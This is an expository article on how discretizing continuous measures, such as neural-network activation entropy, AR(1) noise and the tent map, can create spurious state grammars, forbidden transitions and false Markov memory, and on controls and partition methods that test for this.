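# How discretizing continuous activation measures can produce apparent state grammars

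## From a continuous measurement to a table of states and transitions

An *activation* is the vector of numbers inside a neural network at one layer and one position in the input. Researchers often summarize activations with a single continuous quantity, an *activation measure*, such as the vector's length, how sharply its path bends from layer to layer, or the entropy (uncertainty) of the prediction read from it. Many studies then divide the measure's range into a few labelled states, count which label follows which, and interpret the table of counts as a *state grammar*, a claim that transitions between labels follow rules, such as preferred paths or forbidden steps. Neuroscientists do the same with brain recordings, and chemists with simulated proteins. Sometimes the system does have discrete states, but the division into labels can also produce an apparent grammar when it has none.

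A small invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose a language model reads sixteen words, and the entropy of its next-word prediction, in bits, comes out as

1.2, 1.6, 2.3, 2.9, 3.4, 3.8, 3.1, 2.6, 1.9, 1.4, 1.1, 1.7, 2.4, 3.3, 3.6, 2.7.

Call a reading low (L) below 2, middle (M) from 2 to 3, and high (H) above 3. The three intervals form a *partition*, a division of the range into regions that each have their own label, and *binning* is the act of applying it. What remains is the *symbol sequence*:

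L L M M H H H M L L L L M H H M

The *transition matrix* comes from walking along this sequence and counting pairs. The entry for labels $i$ and $j$ is

$$\hat T_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of times } j \text{ comes right after } i}{\text{number of times anything comes right after } i}.$$

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, applies this formula to labelled transformer activations with two precautions: pairs count only within a sequence, so that the end of one text and the start of the next never make a transition, and a small constant added to the counts smooths the estimates. Without the constant, the sixteen entropies give this table:

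| From \ to | low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| middle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| high | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The diagonal holds the *self-transition rates*, the probability that a label follows itself. The table looks like a grammar in which low and high tend to repeat, middle is a state passed through, and low and high never follow each other directly. That last pattern would appear whatever produced the numbers, because the largest step in the series is 0.9 bits and the middle bin is 1 bit wide, so no reading could jump over it.

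### Three ways of cutting

Quantile thresholds are the simplest choice. The researcher places the cuts so that each label gets an equal share of the readings, which the cuts at 2 and 3 very nearly do (six low, five middle, five high). This method doesn't assume that states exist, but it can't show whether they do either, because any series of distinct numbers can be split into three equally full bins.

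In *k-means clustering*, the researcher chooses a number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each reading to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its readings, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It works on vectors as well as single numbers, so it is a natural choice for activations. On the sixteen entropies, with k set to 3, it produces exactly the same low, middle and high groups, with centres near 1.5, 2.6 and 3.4. This agreement is only weak confirmation of the groups, because the readings are spread fairly evenly between 1.1 and 3.8 and the algorithm has to put its boundaries somewhere.

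Treating the clusters as states requires a further assumption. In *Finite State Machine Induction*, Das and Mozer use a recurrent network (one that feeds its own activation back in at every step) that clusters its activations while it learns. They explicitly assume that the task needs a finite set of discrete states, and that the actual activation is one of those states corrupted by noise. Clustering removes the noise if this is true, but it removes part of the signal if the activations really vary continuously.

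A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) includes discrete states in the model. An unobserved *latent state* follows a Markov chain, and each state emits observations from its own distribution. Researchers fit the transition probabilities and the distributions together. Unlike k-means, this method uses the order of the readings, but it also makes the most assumptions. In the standard form, a reading depends only on the current latent state, so neighbouring readings are related only through their states. A slow drift violates that assumption, and a fitted HMM can only approximate the drift as a series of steps between states.

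### Memory in the labels

A sequence has the *Markov property* if the present label is all one needs from the past to predict the next one. More generally, its *Markov order* is the number of past labels needed to predict the next one as well as the whole past does. Cafaro, Lord and colleagues (2015), in *Causation Entropy from Symbolic Representations of Dynamical Systems*, write the condition for order k as

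$$P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, s_{t-2}, \dots) = P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, \dots, s_{t-k}),$$

where $s_t$ is the label at time $t$ and k is the smallest number for which the equation holds. Order 0 means independent draws, like coin tosses. A transition matrix is a complete account of the rules only when the order is 0 or 1.

In the entropy example, the label that follows "middle" may depend on the label before it. Only one middle reading that came down from high has a successor, and that successor is low. None of the middle readings that came from below went on to low. Sixteen readings are far too few to establish anything, but the pattern has a clear explanation, since "middle" covers both the way up and the way down, and only the previous label tells them apart. Cafaro and colleagues found that the Markov order of a simple chaotic system depends sensitively on where the bin boundaries fall, even with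 unlimited data, and that finer bins do not necessarily restore the original system's order. Even a generating partition, whose symbol sequences identify the underlying trajectories uniquely, need not produce labels with the Markov property.

When does merging states do no harm? Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, answered this exactly for chains with finitely many states. Their condition, *lumpability*, is that all states in a merged block have the same total probability of entering each other block. Then, and only then, the merged process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities wherever it starts. They illustrate it with the weather in the Land of Oz:

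| Today \ tomorrow | rain | nice | snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Rain and snow can be merged into a single state, "bad", because a nice day follows each with probability 1/4. Knowing whether it rained or snowed therefore doesn't help predict whether the next day will be nice.

Merging nice and snow into "no rain" violates the condition, since rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy one with probability 1/4. If it rained on Monday but not on Tuesday, Tuesday was nice or snowy with equal probability, so the chance of rain on Wednesday is 3/8. If Wednesday is rainless too, it was probably snowy (4 chances in 5, because a nice day never follows a nice day), and the chance of rain on Thursday drops to 3/10. After a third rainless day the chance is 9/28, and after a fourth it is 6/19. It continues to alternate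 above and below about 0.317, getting closer without ever settling. However many past labels one keeps, one more can still change the forecast slightly, so the merger has turned a three-state chain of order 1 into a two-label sequence of infinite order.

The counted table doesn't show this. In a long record, rain would follow a rainless day one time in three, and that frequency is correct. The error appears when someone uses the table as a rule and multiplies its probabilities to predict two days ahead. The table then gives a 5/12 chance of rain two days after rain, but the true chance is 7/16. The difference is small enough that it would take a fair amount of data to notice.

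Kemeny and Snell explain that past labels help predict the next one because they give information about which state inside the block the system occupies. This suggests that a merge could also be harmless if every possible past left the same probabilities for the states inside the block. Kemeny and Snell call the broader case *weak lumpability*, in which the labels form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution, though perhaps not all. Other merges produce labels with a longer but finite memory, and *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) characterises when that happens.

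Harmless merges seem to be the exception. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, simulate a hundred agents in two communities of fifty, with weaker ties between the communities than within them. The agents mostly copy one another's yes-or-no opinions. The total number of yes opinions does not have the Markov property, but the pair of counts, one per community, does. When all the ties are equally strong, the total has the Markov property too. The researchers also prove that older labels can improve a prediction by no more than knowing the exact underlying state would.

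Binning a continuous measure also merges states, since it gives every value in an interval the same label. The merge is harmless only if, for example, an entropy of 2.1 is as likely to move into the high bin as an entropy of 2.9 in the same bin. This is almost never true in a series that changes gradually, so thresholds on a smooth measure usually add memory to the labels, even if the measure itself has none. The exception is a *metastable state*, a region that a system stays in far longer than it takes to move around inside it or cross to another. By the time the system leaves such a region, where it entered hardly matters, so using one label for the whole region loses very little information.

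### What counts as a state

Automata theory, the study of abstract machines that read symbols one at a time, has a strict definition of a state. Two input histories share a state only if the machine would respond the same way after either one to every future input. For example, suppose a machine reads zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd. The histories 1 and 0100 share a state because no continuation can make their outputs differ, while 1 and 11 do not because their outputs already differ. The machine needs only two states, one for odd counts and one for even counts, however long the input.

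Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, objects that researchers who cluster a network's activations ignore this definition. Clustering groups activations by position rather than by what follows from them. Distant activations may be functionally equivalent, and nearby ones may lead to different behaviour some steps later. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, argue that a region of activation space is a single functional state only if every point in it gives the same outputs for all possible future inputs. They accept that many networks meet this requirement, and that a finite-state description is then the proper one.

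A probabilistic version, for systems that one can only watch, assigns two histories to the same *causal state* if they give the same probability distribution over the entire future. *Computational Mechanics* reaches causal states through a series of partitions. The first groups histories that give the same distribution for the next observation, and later ones require the distributions to match over longer stretches. A transition matrix describes only the next step.

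The Markov property alone is also too weak a test. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, point out that one could lump every possible condition of a system into a single state and predict with perfect accuracy that the system will stay in it. They want the coarsest partition that keeps all the available information about future observations. In their account, the observer decides what to measure, but the system's dynamics determine whether the resulting partition has the Markov property.

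### Three claims a grammar can carry

A state grammar may simply describe the symbol sequence. For example, with cuts at 2 and 3, high never came right after low in the sixteen entropies. We can check this kind of claim by counting, and it is valid as a summary of the record.

It may instead describe dynamics that survive a change of bins. Here the example fails badly. Move the cuts to 2.5 and 2.8 and the same numbers become

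L L L H H H H M L L L L L H H M

Now low goes straight to high both times, while high comes down only through middle. The direct step from low to high, which was absent under the previous partition, has become the only way up, and the table describes a one-way cycle. Neither partition shows a direct drop from high to low, but that rule also depends on the cuts. With cuts at 2 and 2.5, the fall from 2.6 to 1.9 goes directly from high to low. Low and high tend to persist under all three partitions, as expected of an entropy that changes by less than a bit at a time, and this persistence can be described without states.

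Alternatively, the grammar may describe discrete states that the system uses. Showing this requires more than stable counts. Activations with the same label should be interchangeable in their effect on later behaviour, and pushing the system from one state to another should change what it does next in the way the grammar predicts. Abdullah X similarly distinguishes whether a simple decoder can read a known state from the activations, whether the labels recover the true transition probabilities on new sequences, and whether swapping activations between states changes the output accordingly. Success on one of these does not establish the others.

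An *artifact* is a claim about the symbol sequence presented as a claim about dynamics that don't depend on the choice of bins, or about states that the system uses. The counts behind an artifact are usually correct, but the inference drawn from them is mistaken.

*Surrogate data* are artificial series that keep chosen properties of a recording, such as its autocorrelation (how strongly readings a given number of steps apart resemble each other), and are otherwise random. If dividing them into states in the same way as the recording produces the same table, the table is not evidence of anything beyond those properties.

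## Quantile bins applied to autocorrelated noise

The first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), makes a good first test because it has no discrete states and its transition matrix follows from its definition. Each value is a fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard Gaussian draws and φ lies between 0 and 1. The square root keeps the variance of $x$ at 1. Readings $k$ steps apart have correlation $\varphi^k$, so at φ = 0.9 the series changes slowly, as many real measurements do. Its values follow a single bell curve centered on zero, with no gaps or clusters. The process has Markov order 1.

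### The median split

Call a reading high if it is above zero and low otherwise. How often does a label follow itself?

Treat $x_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ as the coordinates of a point in a plane. They are independent Gaussians with equal variance, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The condition $x_t > 0$ picks out a half-plane. The condition $x_{t+1} > 0$ picks out another, rotated from the first by the angle arccos φ. The two overlap in a wedge of angle π − arccos φ, and an equal wedge on the opposite side holds the points where both readings are low. Dividing the two wedges by the full circle gives

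$$P(\text{stay}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos\varphi}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\varphi}{\pi}.$$

At φ = 0.9, the probability that consecutive readings share a label is 0.856. Each run of one label lasts seven readings on average, so the series could easily be mistaken for one from a system with two stable states.

For a median split, the self-transition rate contains no information beyond the autocorrelation φ. *Low-complexity Architecture for AR(1) Inference* (Borges, Cintra and colleagues, 2020) uses the formula in reverse to estimate φ on low-power hardware, as φ = cos(π(1 − λ)), where λ is the observed self-transition rate. Counting sign changes takes less computation than multiplying readings.

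### Memory that the process does not have

Borges and colleagues also repeat a claim, which they credit to Kedem as a theorem, that the high and low labels of a Gaussian AR(1) form a Markov chain. The claim is false, and three consecutive readings are enough to show it.

Finch (2019), in *Number of Sign Changes*, gives the *orthant probability* for an AR(1), meaning the probability that every variable in a group has a specified sign. For three consecutive positive readings it is

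$$P(+++) = \frac18 + \frac{1}{4\pi}\left[2\arcsin\varphi + \arcsin\varphi^2\right].$$

At φ = 0.9, the probability of three consecutive positive readings is 0.378, and the probability of two is 0.428. After two positive readings, the probability that the next is also positive is 0.378/0.428, or 0.884. After a negative reading followed by a positive one, it is 0.695. If the binned sequence were a first-order Markov chain, both conditional probabilities would be 0.856.

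This happens because a reading that has just crossed the threshold is usually still close to it, so a small change can move it back across. A reading that has been on the same side for two steps has probably moved farther away. The previous label therefore gives some information about distance from the threshold that the current label, "high", leaves out. This is the same failure of lumpability as in the Land of Oz example, but with a continuum of states inside each block.

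Adding one more past label doesn't fix the problem. Finch's four-variable formula, evaluated at φ = 0.5, implies that after two identical labels the chance of a third is 0.675 if the label before them was different, and 0.690 if it was the same. The gap is small, but a long enough record would reveal it. A researcher testing for Markov order could then report that the states have memory reaching back several steps, even though the underlying process has a memory of only one step.

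Visit lengths are also misleading. At φ = 0.9, 31% of visits last a single reading, but a two-state Markov chain with the same self-transition rate would produce only 14%. Since the average length is the same, the AR(1) must also have more very long visits. The short and long visits all come from one rule, so sorting them into brief excursions and true occupancies would be a mistake. *Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* (2026) treats a binned series as a Markov chain and acknowledges that this is an assumption. Here the assumption fails even for the simplest process and the simplest cut.

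### Terciles and the middle state that is never skipped

Three equally likely bins put the cuts at −0.43 and 0.43. Numerical integration of the two-variable Gaussian distribution at φ = 0.9 gives these probabilities, rounded to three places:

| From \ to | low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.804 | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| middle | 0.190 | 0.619 | 0.190 |
| high | 0.006 | 0.190 | 0.804 |

With independent readings every entry would be 1/3. The table supports the same grammar as the sixteen entropies did.

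These patterns all follow from φ and the position of the cuts. The middle bin has a neighbour on each side and the outer bins have only one, so visits to the middle bin average 2.6 readings and visits to the outer bins average 5.1. Direct jumps between the outer bins are rare because the noise in a single step has a standard deviation of 0.44, while the middle bin is 0.86 wide. Even a reading at the upper edge of the low bin has only a 3% chance of reaching the high bin in one step. Most low readings start further down, so the average chance is about 0.6%.

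In a record of 300 readings, one would expect about 0.6 direct jumps from low to high, so an empty cell for that transition would be unsurprising. An analyst could easily mark the step as forbidden, but the middle state seems never to be skipped because the underlying measure is continuous.

These results don't depend on the measurements looking Gaussian. Leznik (2026), in *The Temporal Markov Transition Field*, notes that quantile labels depend only on the rank order of the readings, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves the transition matrix unchanged. For example, the exponential of an AR(1) process is always positive and strongly skewed, rather like the length of a vector, yet its transition matrix is exactly the one in the table above.

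### What changes the table

Stronger autocorrelation makes the apparent states more stable and the middle harder to skip:

| φ | stay, median split | stay in low tercile | stay in middle tercile | low to high tercile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.549 | 0.378 | 0.140 |
| 0.9 | 0.856 | 0.804 | 0.619 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.877 | less than one in a billion |

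Leznik correctly associates a heavy diagonal with persistence and slowly drifting series, neither of which requires states. But Leznik wrongly assigns the uniform table to a random walk instead of to independent draws (the top row). A random walk moves by small steps from its current position, so its table has a heavy diagonal.

Changing the sampling interval has the same effect as changing φ, because keeping every $k$-th reading replaces φ with $\varphi^k$. If a researcher keeps every fifth reading of the φ = 0.9 process, the correlation falls to 0.59 and the self-transition rate of the median split falls to 0.701. Raising the original one-step table to the fifth power gives a predicted rate of only 0.592. The table underestimates how long the process stays on one side because it omits how far each reading is from the threshold.

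Sampling more often raises the self-transition rate but shortens the visits. Suppose the series came from a continuous-time version of the process, and the researcher recorded it ten times as often. The self-transition rate would rise from 0.856 to 0.954, but the average visit would shrink from 7.0 to 2.2 of the original time steps, because finer sampling picks up brief crossings that coarser sampling missed. Even finer sampling would shorten the average visit further, toward zero. A "typical dwell time" of seven steps would therefore depend on the sampling rate. If the system really switched between two states, the measured dwell time would level off once sampling was fast enough.

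Dividing the same process into more bins weakens the no-skipping rule, because each bin becomes narrower relative to a single step. The rule holds well with three bins and less well with five. With five equally full bins at φ = 0.9, a reading in the lowest bin stays there with probability 0.750, moves to the next bin with probability 0.216, and skips past that bin with probability 0.034.

Finer partitions also leave fewer observations for each transition. *Inspectable Neural Markov Models for Non-Stationary Time Series* (2026) uses up to 55 quantile bins for daily financial data, which allows 3,025 transitions. More than 99% of them occur fewer than five times in the training set. For most of the zeros in such a table, we can't tell whether the transition is forbidden or the record was too short to include it, so the paper abandons direct counting.

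### Equal flows in both directions

A Gaussian AR(1) is *reversible*, meaning that a recording played backwards has the same statistics as one played forwards. The correlation between two readings depends only on how far apart they are in time, and for a Gaussian process with constant mean and variance, the correlations determine all the other statistics. For any two bins A and B, a step from A to B is therefore as common as a step from B to A. In the tercile example, 6.3% of all steps go from low to middle and 6.3% go from middle to low. The same holds for longer paths, so low–middle–high is as frequent as high–middle–low.

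These are frequencies among all steps, whereas the entries of a transition matrix are conditional on the starting label. With unequal bins, the entries for opposite directions can differ even though the flows balance. If "high" means the top tenth of readings, a high reading's chance of being followed by a lower one is nine times a lower reading's chance of being followed by a high one, because there are nine times as many lower readings. A diagram with arrows weighted by transition probability would appear to show a strong tendency to leave the high state. Multiplying each entry by the frequency of its starting label recovers the equal flows.

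A sequence with only two labels can't reveal a direction, because moves up and down must alternate. With three or more labels, a stationary Gaussian AR(1) process can't produce a persistent cycle such as low to high to middle to low. *Review of Nonlinear Methods and Modelling* recommends testing for time-reversibility on these grounds, as a way to reject a linear stochastic process. However, irreversibility rules out a linear process only when the noise is Gaussian. A linear process driven by occasional large positive shocks rises abruptly and decays slowly, so its recording clearly looks different in reverse. Trends can also produce one-way paths through the labels.

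Chance can also produce a directed cycle in a short record. Leznik's worked example includes the six values 12, 85, 45, 18, 78, 42, whose tercile labels run low, high, middle, low, high, middle. The transition matrix for this segment is a perfect one-way cycle with every entry 0 or 1, but it is based on only five transitions, and Leznik's rule of thumb for three bins requires at least 45. A directed cycle in a long record is still better evidence against plain autocorrelated noise than a heavy diagonal or a missing jump, though it doesn't by itself show that the states are discrete.

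### Why shuffling the labels doesn't help

The most common control is to repeatedly shuffle the labels and recount the transitions. If the real counts fall far outside the range of the shuffled counts, the researcher concludes that the grammar is not due to chance.

Binned AR(1) noise passes this test easily. In 300 readings at φ = 0.9, low follows low about 80 times. In the shuffled copies it does so about 33 times, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the real count is about twelve standard deviations higher. Shuffling keeps the share of each label but destroys the autocorrelation, which produces the entire pattern. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) lists this shuffle as a test of only one hypothesis, that the data are independent draws from a single distribution. Rejecting that hypothesis is correct here, and more data makes the rejection stronger, but hardly anyone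 would have believed the hypothesis of a slowly changing measure.

The same mistake has affected research on attention. Many psychologists have reported that attention switches between objects several times a second, after comparing rhythms in people's accuracy with time-shuffled data. In *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure*, Brookshire (2022) simulated 1,000 experiments in which accuracy followed an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5 and no rhythm. Two published shuffling methods found a significant rhythm in 23% and 74% of them, while the acceptable rate is 5%. The rate was 2.7% when Brookshire instead compared each simulated series with artificial series generated from an AR(1) fitted to it.

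Autocorrelation causes only some of those false positives. In simulations where the accuracy curve was white noise but stayed the same from trial to trial, the two methods still gave false positive rates of 22% and 47%. Shuffling across trials also destroys this consistency, and that loss accounts for nearly all of the first method's false positives. Some effects remain under the stricter control. *Attention rhythmically samples multi-feature objects in working memory* analysed its data both ways and found comparable rhythms with each, although the results differed in part.

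For a transition matrix, the equivalent control is to fit an AR(1) model to the continuous readings, simulate many series of the same length, and bin each one by the same procedure. If autocorrelation explains the self-transition rates, the missing jump and the extra memory, all three should reappear in the simulated series. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) warns that surrogates are stationary by construction, so a recording that drifts may differ from them only because of the drift.

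The choice of control also matters in neural tracking, which correlates brain recordings with speech. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* that every randomization procedure has its own null hypothesis. They prefer to pair each brain response with the wrong stretch of speech, which breaks the relation between the two signals but preserves the autocorrelation of each. This works well with two signals, but a transition matrix comes from only one, so the researcher has to model the autocorrelation instead.

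### The same matrices as deliberate approximations

Economists have been turning autoregressive processes into transition matrices for decades, knowing that the states aren't real. Productivity or income in their models often follows an AR(1) process, and a computer can solve a household's or a planner's decision problem far more easily if the process takes only a few values. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses a 15-state chain in place of an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.9 to simplify calculation.

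Kopecky and Suen (2009), in *Finite State Markov-Chain Approximations to Highly Persistent Processes*, compare the main approximation methods. Tauchen's method (1986) uses an evenly spaced grid of values. For each grid point, it computes the probability that one step of the process, starting exactly there, lands in the interval around each grid point. A later method by Adda and Cooper uses equally likely bins and the probabilities of moving between them, so with three bins its matrix is the tercile table above.

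Rouwenhorst's 1995 method chooses the matrix so that the chain has the same mean, variance and first-order autocorrelation as the AR(1), rather than trying to reproduce movements between bins. With two states, the self-transition rate is (1 + φ)/2, or 0.95 at φ = 0.9, compared with 0.856 from the median split. An economist can use either rate without contradiction, though at least one would have to be wrong if the two states were real. The median-split rate is how often the sign persists. Rouwenhorst's rate is higher because a variable with only two values has to keep its value more often to be as strongly autocorrelated as the original.

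Economists ask how much error such a chain introduces, which they can measure because they know the continuous process. Kopecky and Suen find that a popular alternative, the Tauchen–Hussey method, gets the variability of output in a standard growth model wrong by 25% when φ is 0.9 and by 61% when it is 0.979. Janssens and McCrary (2023), in *Finite-State Markov-Chain Approximations*, describe any finite chain for a continuous process as a misspecified model from the outset. They object to binning in particular because it matches only one-step transitions, which is also why the five-step prediction above went wrong.

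Their own method simulates the continuous process and fits a hidden Markov model (HMM) to the result. They prove that, under certain smoothness and boundedness conditions, an HMM with enough latent states can approximate the true process as closely as desired, and they find that more persistent processes need more states. This is reassuring for an economist, but for someone trying to discover how many states a system has, it means that an HMM's fit can keep improving with each added state even when the system has no discrete states.

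## A chaotic map cut at the wrong threshold

Autocorrelation is not the only source of misleading grammars. The *tent map* has no randomness and no autocorrelation, yet it gives strict transition rules under some partitions and none under others. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it if it is below 1/2, and otherwise doubles its distance from 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 1/2 \\ 2(1-x) & \text{if } x \ge 1/2 \end{cases}$$

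This amounts to stretching the interval to twice its length and folding it back onto itself. Starting from 0.37, the map gives

0.37, 0.74, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24, ...

Small differences between starting points double at every step, which makes the map chaotic. A typical trajectory covers the interval evenly in the long run.

### Three cuts, three tables

*Symbolic dynamics* is the study of such systems through their symbol sequences. Write a for a value below the cut and b for a value above it. With the cut at 1/2, the run above becomes

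a b b b a a a b b b b a

One step of the map stretches each half of the interval over the whole interval, so either label can follow any sequence of earlier ones. Each word of $n$ labels comes from a single interval of starting points of length $1/2^n$, so all words of the same length are equally common, as in tosses of a fair coin. The partition is also generating, because each further label halves the range of possible starting points.

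*Topological entropy* measures how fast the number of allowed words grows with their length. If $N_n$ is the number of different words of $n$ labels that can occur, then

$$h = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\ln N_n}{n}.$$

Here $N_n = 2^n$, so the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693. A *forbidden word* is one that never occurs, and forbidden words can only reduce the count.

Now move the cut to 3/4. The same twelve numbers become

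a a a b a a a a a a b a

A value above 3/4 is less than 1/4 away from 1, so the next value is below 1/2, and b never follows b. This is the only restriction, because the values that can follow b fill the lower half of the interval, and the next step stretches that half over the whole interval.

An allowed word of length $n$ is either an allowed word of length $n-1$ followed by a, or an allowed word of length $n-2$ followed by ab. The number of allowed words therefore satisfies $N_n = N_{n-1} + N_{n-2}$, which gives the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. The ratio of successive counts approaches $(1+\sqrt5)/2$, and the entropy falls to the logarithm of that limit, about 0.481.

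Every cut from 2/3 to 3/4 forbids the same words, but the probabilities still change:

| Cut | a followed by b | b followed by b | Topological entropy | Markov order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.481 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.481 | infinite |

The cut at 2/3 is the most misleading. Whatever labels came before, the current value is equally likely to be anywhere in its region, so earlier labels don't help predict the next one once the current label is known. Weak lumpability allows this kind of merging. A researcher would find a two-state Markov chain with one strictly forbidden step, and it would pass any test of the Markov property, even though the system that produced it has one continuous variable and no metastable states.

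With the threshold at 3/4, the forbidden step is the same, but the chance that b comes next depends on how many a's have occurred since the last b. It is 1/4 after one a, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three, and keeps rising toward 1/2. A reader could easily interpret this as a state that needs time to recover before it can occur again.

The AR(1) control from the previous section would not reveal the mistake. The tent map sends $x$ and $1-x$ to the same next value, so the autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero lag, and a fitted AR(1) model would produce independent draws. With the cut at 3/4, b would follow b a quarter of the time in those draws, but it never does in the tent map. The control would therefore correctly rule out linear noise, which is evidence of nonlinear dynamics but not of discrete states.

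### What happens as the cut moves

The entropy falls because a misplaced cut loses information. The values 0.4 and 0.6 both lead to 0.8, so their symbol sequences can differ only in the first label. A cut at 1/2 makes those labels different, but a cut at 3/4 makes them the same, so the two sequences are identical. Moving the cut farther from 1/2 creates more such pairs, so one might expect the entropy to fall steadily.

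In *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000) tried 1,024 positions for the cut. At each one, they labelled a trajectory of about a million points, counted the distinct words of 4 to 18 labels, and estimated the entropy from how fast that count grew with word length. The entropy is ln 2 at the correct cut and zero at the ends of the interval, where only one label is left. In between, the curve resembles a staircase with many flat steps, but it rises as well as falls as the cut moves away from the correct position. They confirmed this with an exact calculation, which represents the allowed words as paths through a finite graph and takes the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the graph's matrix.

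The entropy can rise again because forbidden words can reappear. Bollt and colleagues give the word abbba as an example. With the cut at 3/8, every starting value between about 0.352 and the cut produces it, and no others do. One such trajectory is 0.37, 0.74, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08. If the cut moves down to 5/16, all of those starting values change from a to b, and abbba becomes forbidden. At 1/4 it is allowed again, but it comes from different trajectories, such as 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08, which was coded as aabba when the cut was at 3/8. The word is forbidden for every cut between 2/7 and 6/17 and allowed just outside either end of that range.

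If a rule disappears when the bin boundaries move and returns when they move farther, it may therefore describe different behaviour each time it appears. The number of forbidden transitions is also a poor guide to how badly a threshold is misplaced.

Bollt and colleagues found similar curves for the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional chaotic system, and for recordings of the Belousov–Zhabotinskii reaction, a chemical reaction that can oscillate chaotically. Nobody knows the correct partition for the recordings, so their curve shows only that the result depends on the threshold. Bollt and colleagues conclude that the common practice of choosing a convenient threshold severely misrepresents the system. Their evidence is strong for topological entropy, but they did not test whether every other statistic is distorted as much.

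Cafaro and colleagues also used the tent map when they found that the Markov order is so sensitive to the bin boundaries. The order was 3 with the cut at 0.444, 4 at 0.47, 0 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.516. These numerical estimates ignore very weak memory, so the exact orders may be higher. Finer bins don't help in general, but splitting each bin by which bin its points enter next always lowers an order above 1 by exactly one. This is the same as using pairs of successive labels as the new labels.

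### How researchers look for the right cut

A one-dimensional map needs a cut at each turning point. *Symbolic partition in chaotic maps* (Chai and Lan, 2021) explains this through stretching and folding. A fold brings two regions together, after which their points have the same future. The labels must therefore separate the two regions before the fold, so the boundary belongs at the point where the fold will form.

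In two dimensions the creases are much harder to find. For the Hénon map, the conjectured boundary is a zigzag line, which no single threshold can reproduce. Chai and Lan trace the curve along which the map stretches, find the sharpest bends, and follow them back to the points they came from. They check the result against the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. With a correct partition, the information gained from each new label should approach this rate as the words get longer. It does for one version of the Hénon map, where the rate is about 0.263. Earlier researchers had partitioned that version in several different ways, and more than one can be correct because generating partitions aren't unique.

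This approach requires the equations. Several others can start from recorded data.

**Unstable periodic orbits** are trajectories that repeat exactly, but which the system leaves after the slightest disturbance. A chaotic system contains infinitely many of them, and a generating partition must give each a different repeating word. *Memorial for Dr. Erik Bollt* (Bollt, di Bernardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that first labels a few short orbits to get the rough shape of the partition. It then refines the boundary by giving points on longer orbits the labels of nearby points on shorter ones. The difficulty is finding enough orbits. *From template analysis to generating partitions I* uses 1,594 orbits with periods up to 32, and also uses the way orbits knot around each other to restrict their possible words.

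**Symbolic false nearest neighbours** avoid this problem. Kennel and Buhl (2002), in *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data*, reason that a short sequence of labels should locate the system as precisely as possible. For each moment in the recording, their algorithm finds the other moment with the most similar labels before and after it, then checks whether the original measurements at those two moments are also close. If they are far apart, the partition has given similar labels to different behaviour. The algorithm moves the boundaries to make such errors as rare as it can.

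With 2,000 points from the Ikeda map, another two-dimensional chaotic system, Kennel and Buhl's method produced a partition very close to the one computed from the equations. They also tested it on recordings of the intervals between bubbles and of the heat released in a combustion engine. Large errors were much rarer than with the quantile method of the previous section, which fills bins equally.

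They also explain why one shouldn't choose a partition just because it has the highest entropy, even though a generating partition reaches the maximum. If someone divided the space into tiny boxes and labeled each box at random, a finite recording would look like coin tosses and its measured entropy would be as high as possible, but the labels would be useless for learning about the system.

**Symbolic shadowing** assigns a representative point to each short word and adjusts the labels until the series of representatives follows the recording closely. In *The symbolic partition with generalized Koopman analysis*, Li, Guo and Lan (2025) note that it produces several good candidate partitions, but that methods of this kind can leave no clear way to choose between them.

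Ordinal patterns don't need a threshold, because each label records the rank order of a few successive values, such as "lowest, highest, middle". *Equality of Kolmogorov-Sinai and permutation entropy for one-dimensional maps* (2018) gives their main advantage as partitioning the space automatically, whatever the map. *An approach to comparing Kolmogorov-Sinai and permutation entropy* (Unakafova, 2015) cites a proof that, for maps made of finitely many rising and falling pieces, the entropy of these patterns equals the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, the highest rate of information that any finite partition can extract.

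That equality holds only in the limit of long patterns. Two-value patterns record only whether the series went up or down, and the tent map goes down exactly when the current value is above 2/3. Two-value patterns therefore give the same sequence as the misplaced cut at 2/3, and "b never follows b" means that the series never falls twice in a row. Short ordinal patterns can produce an apparent grammar as easily as thresholds can.

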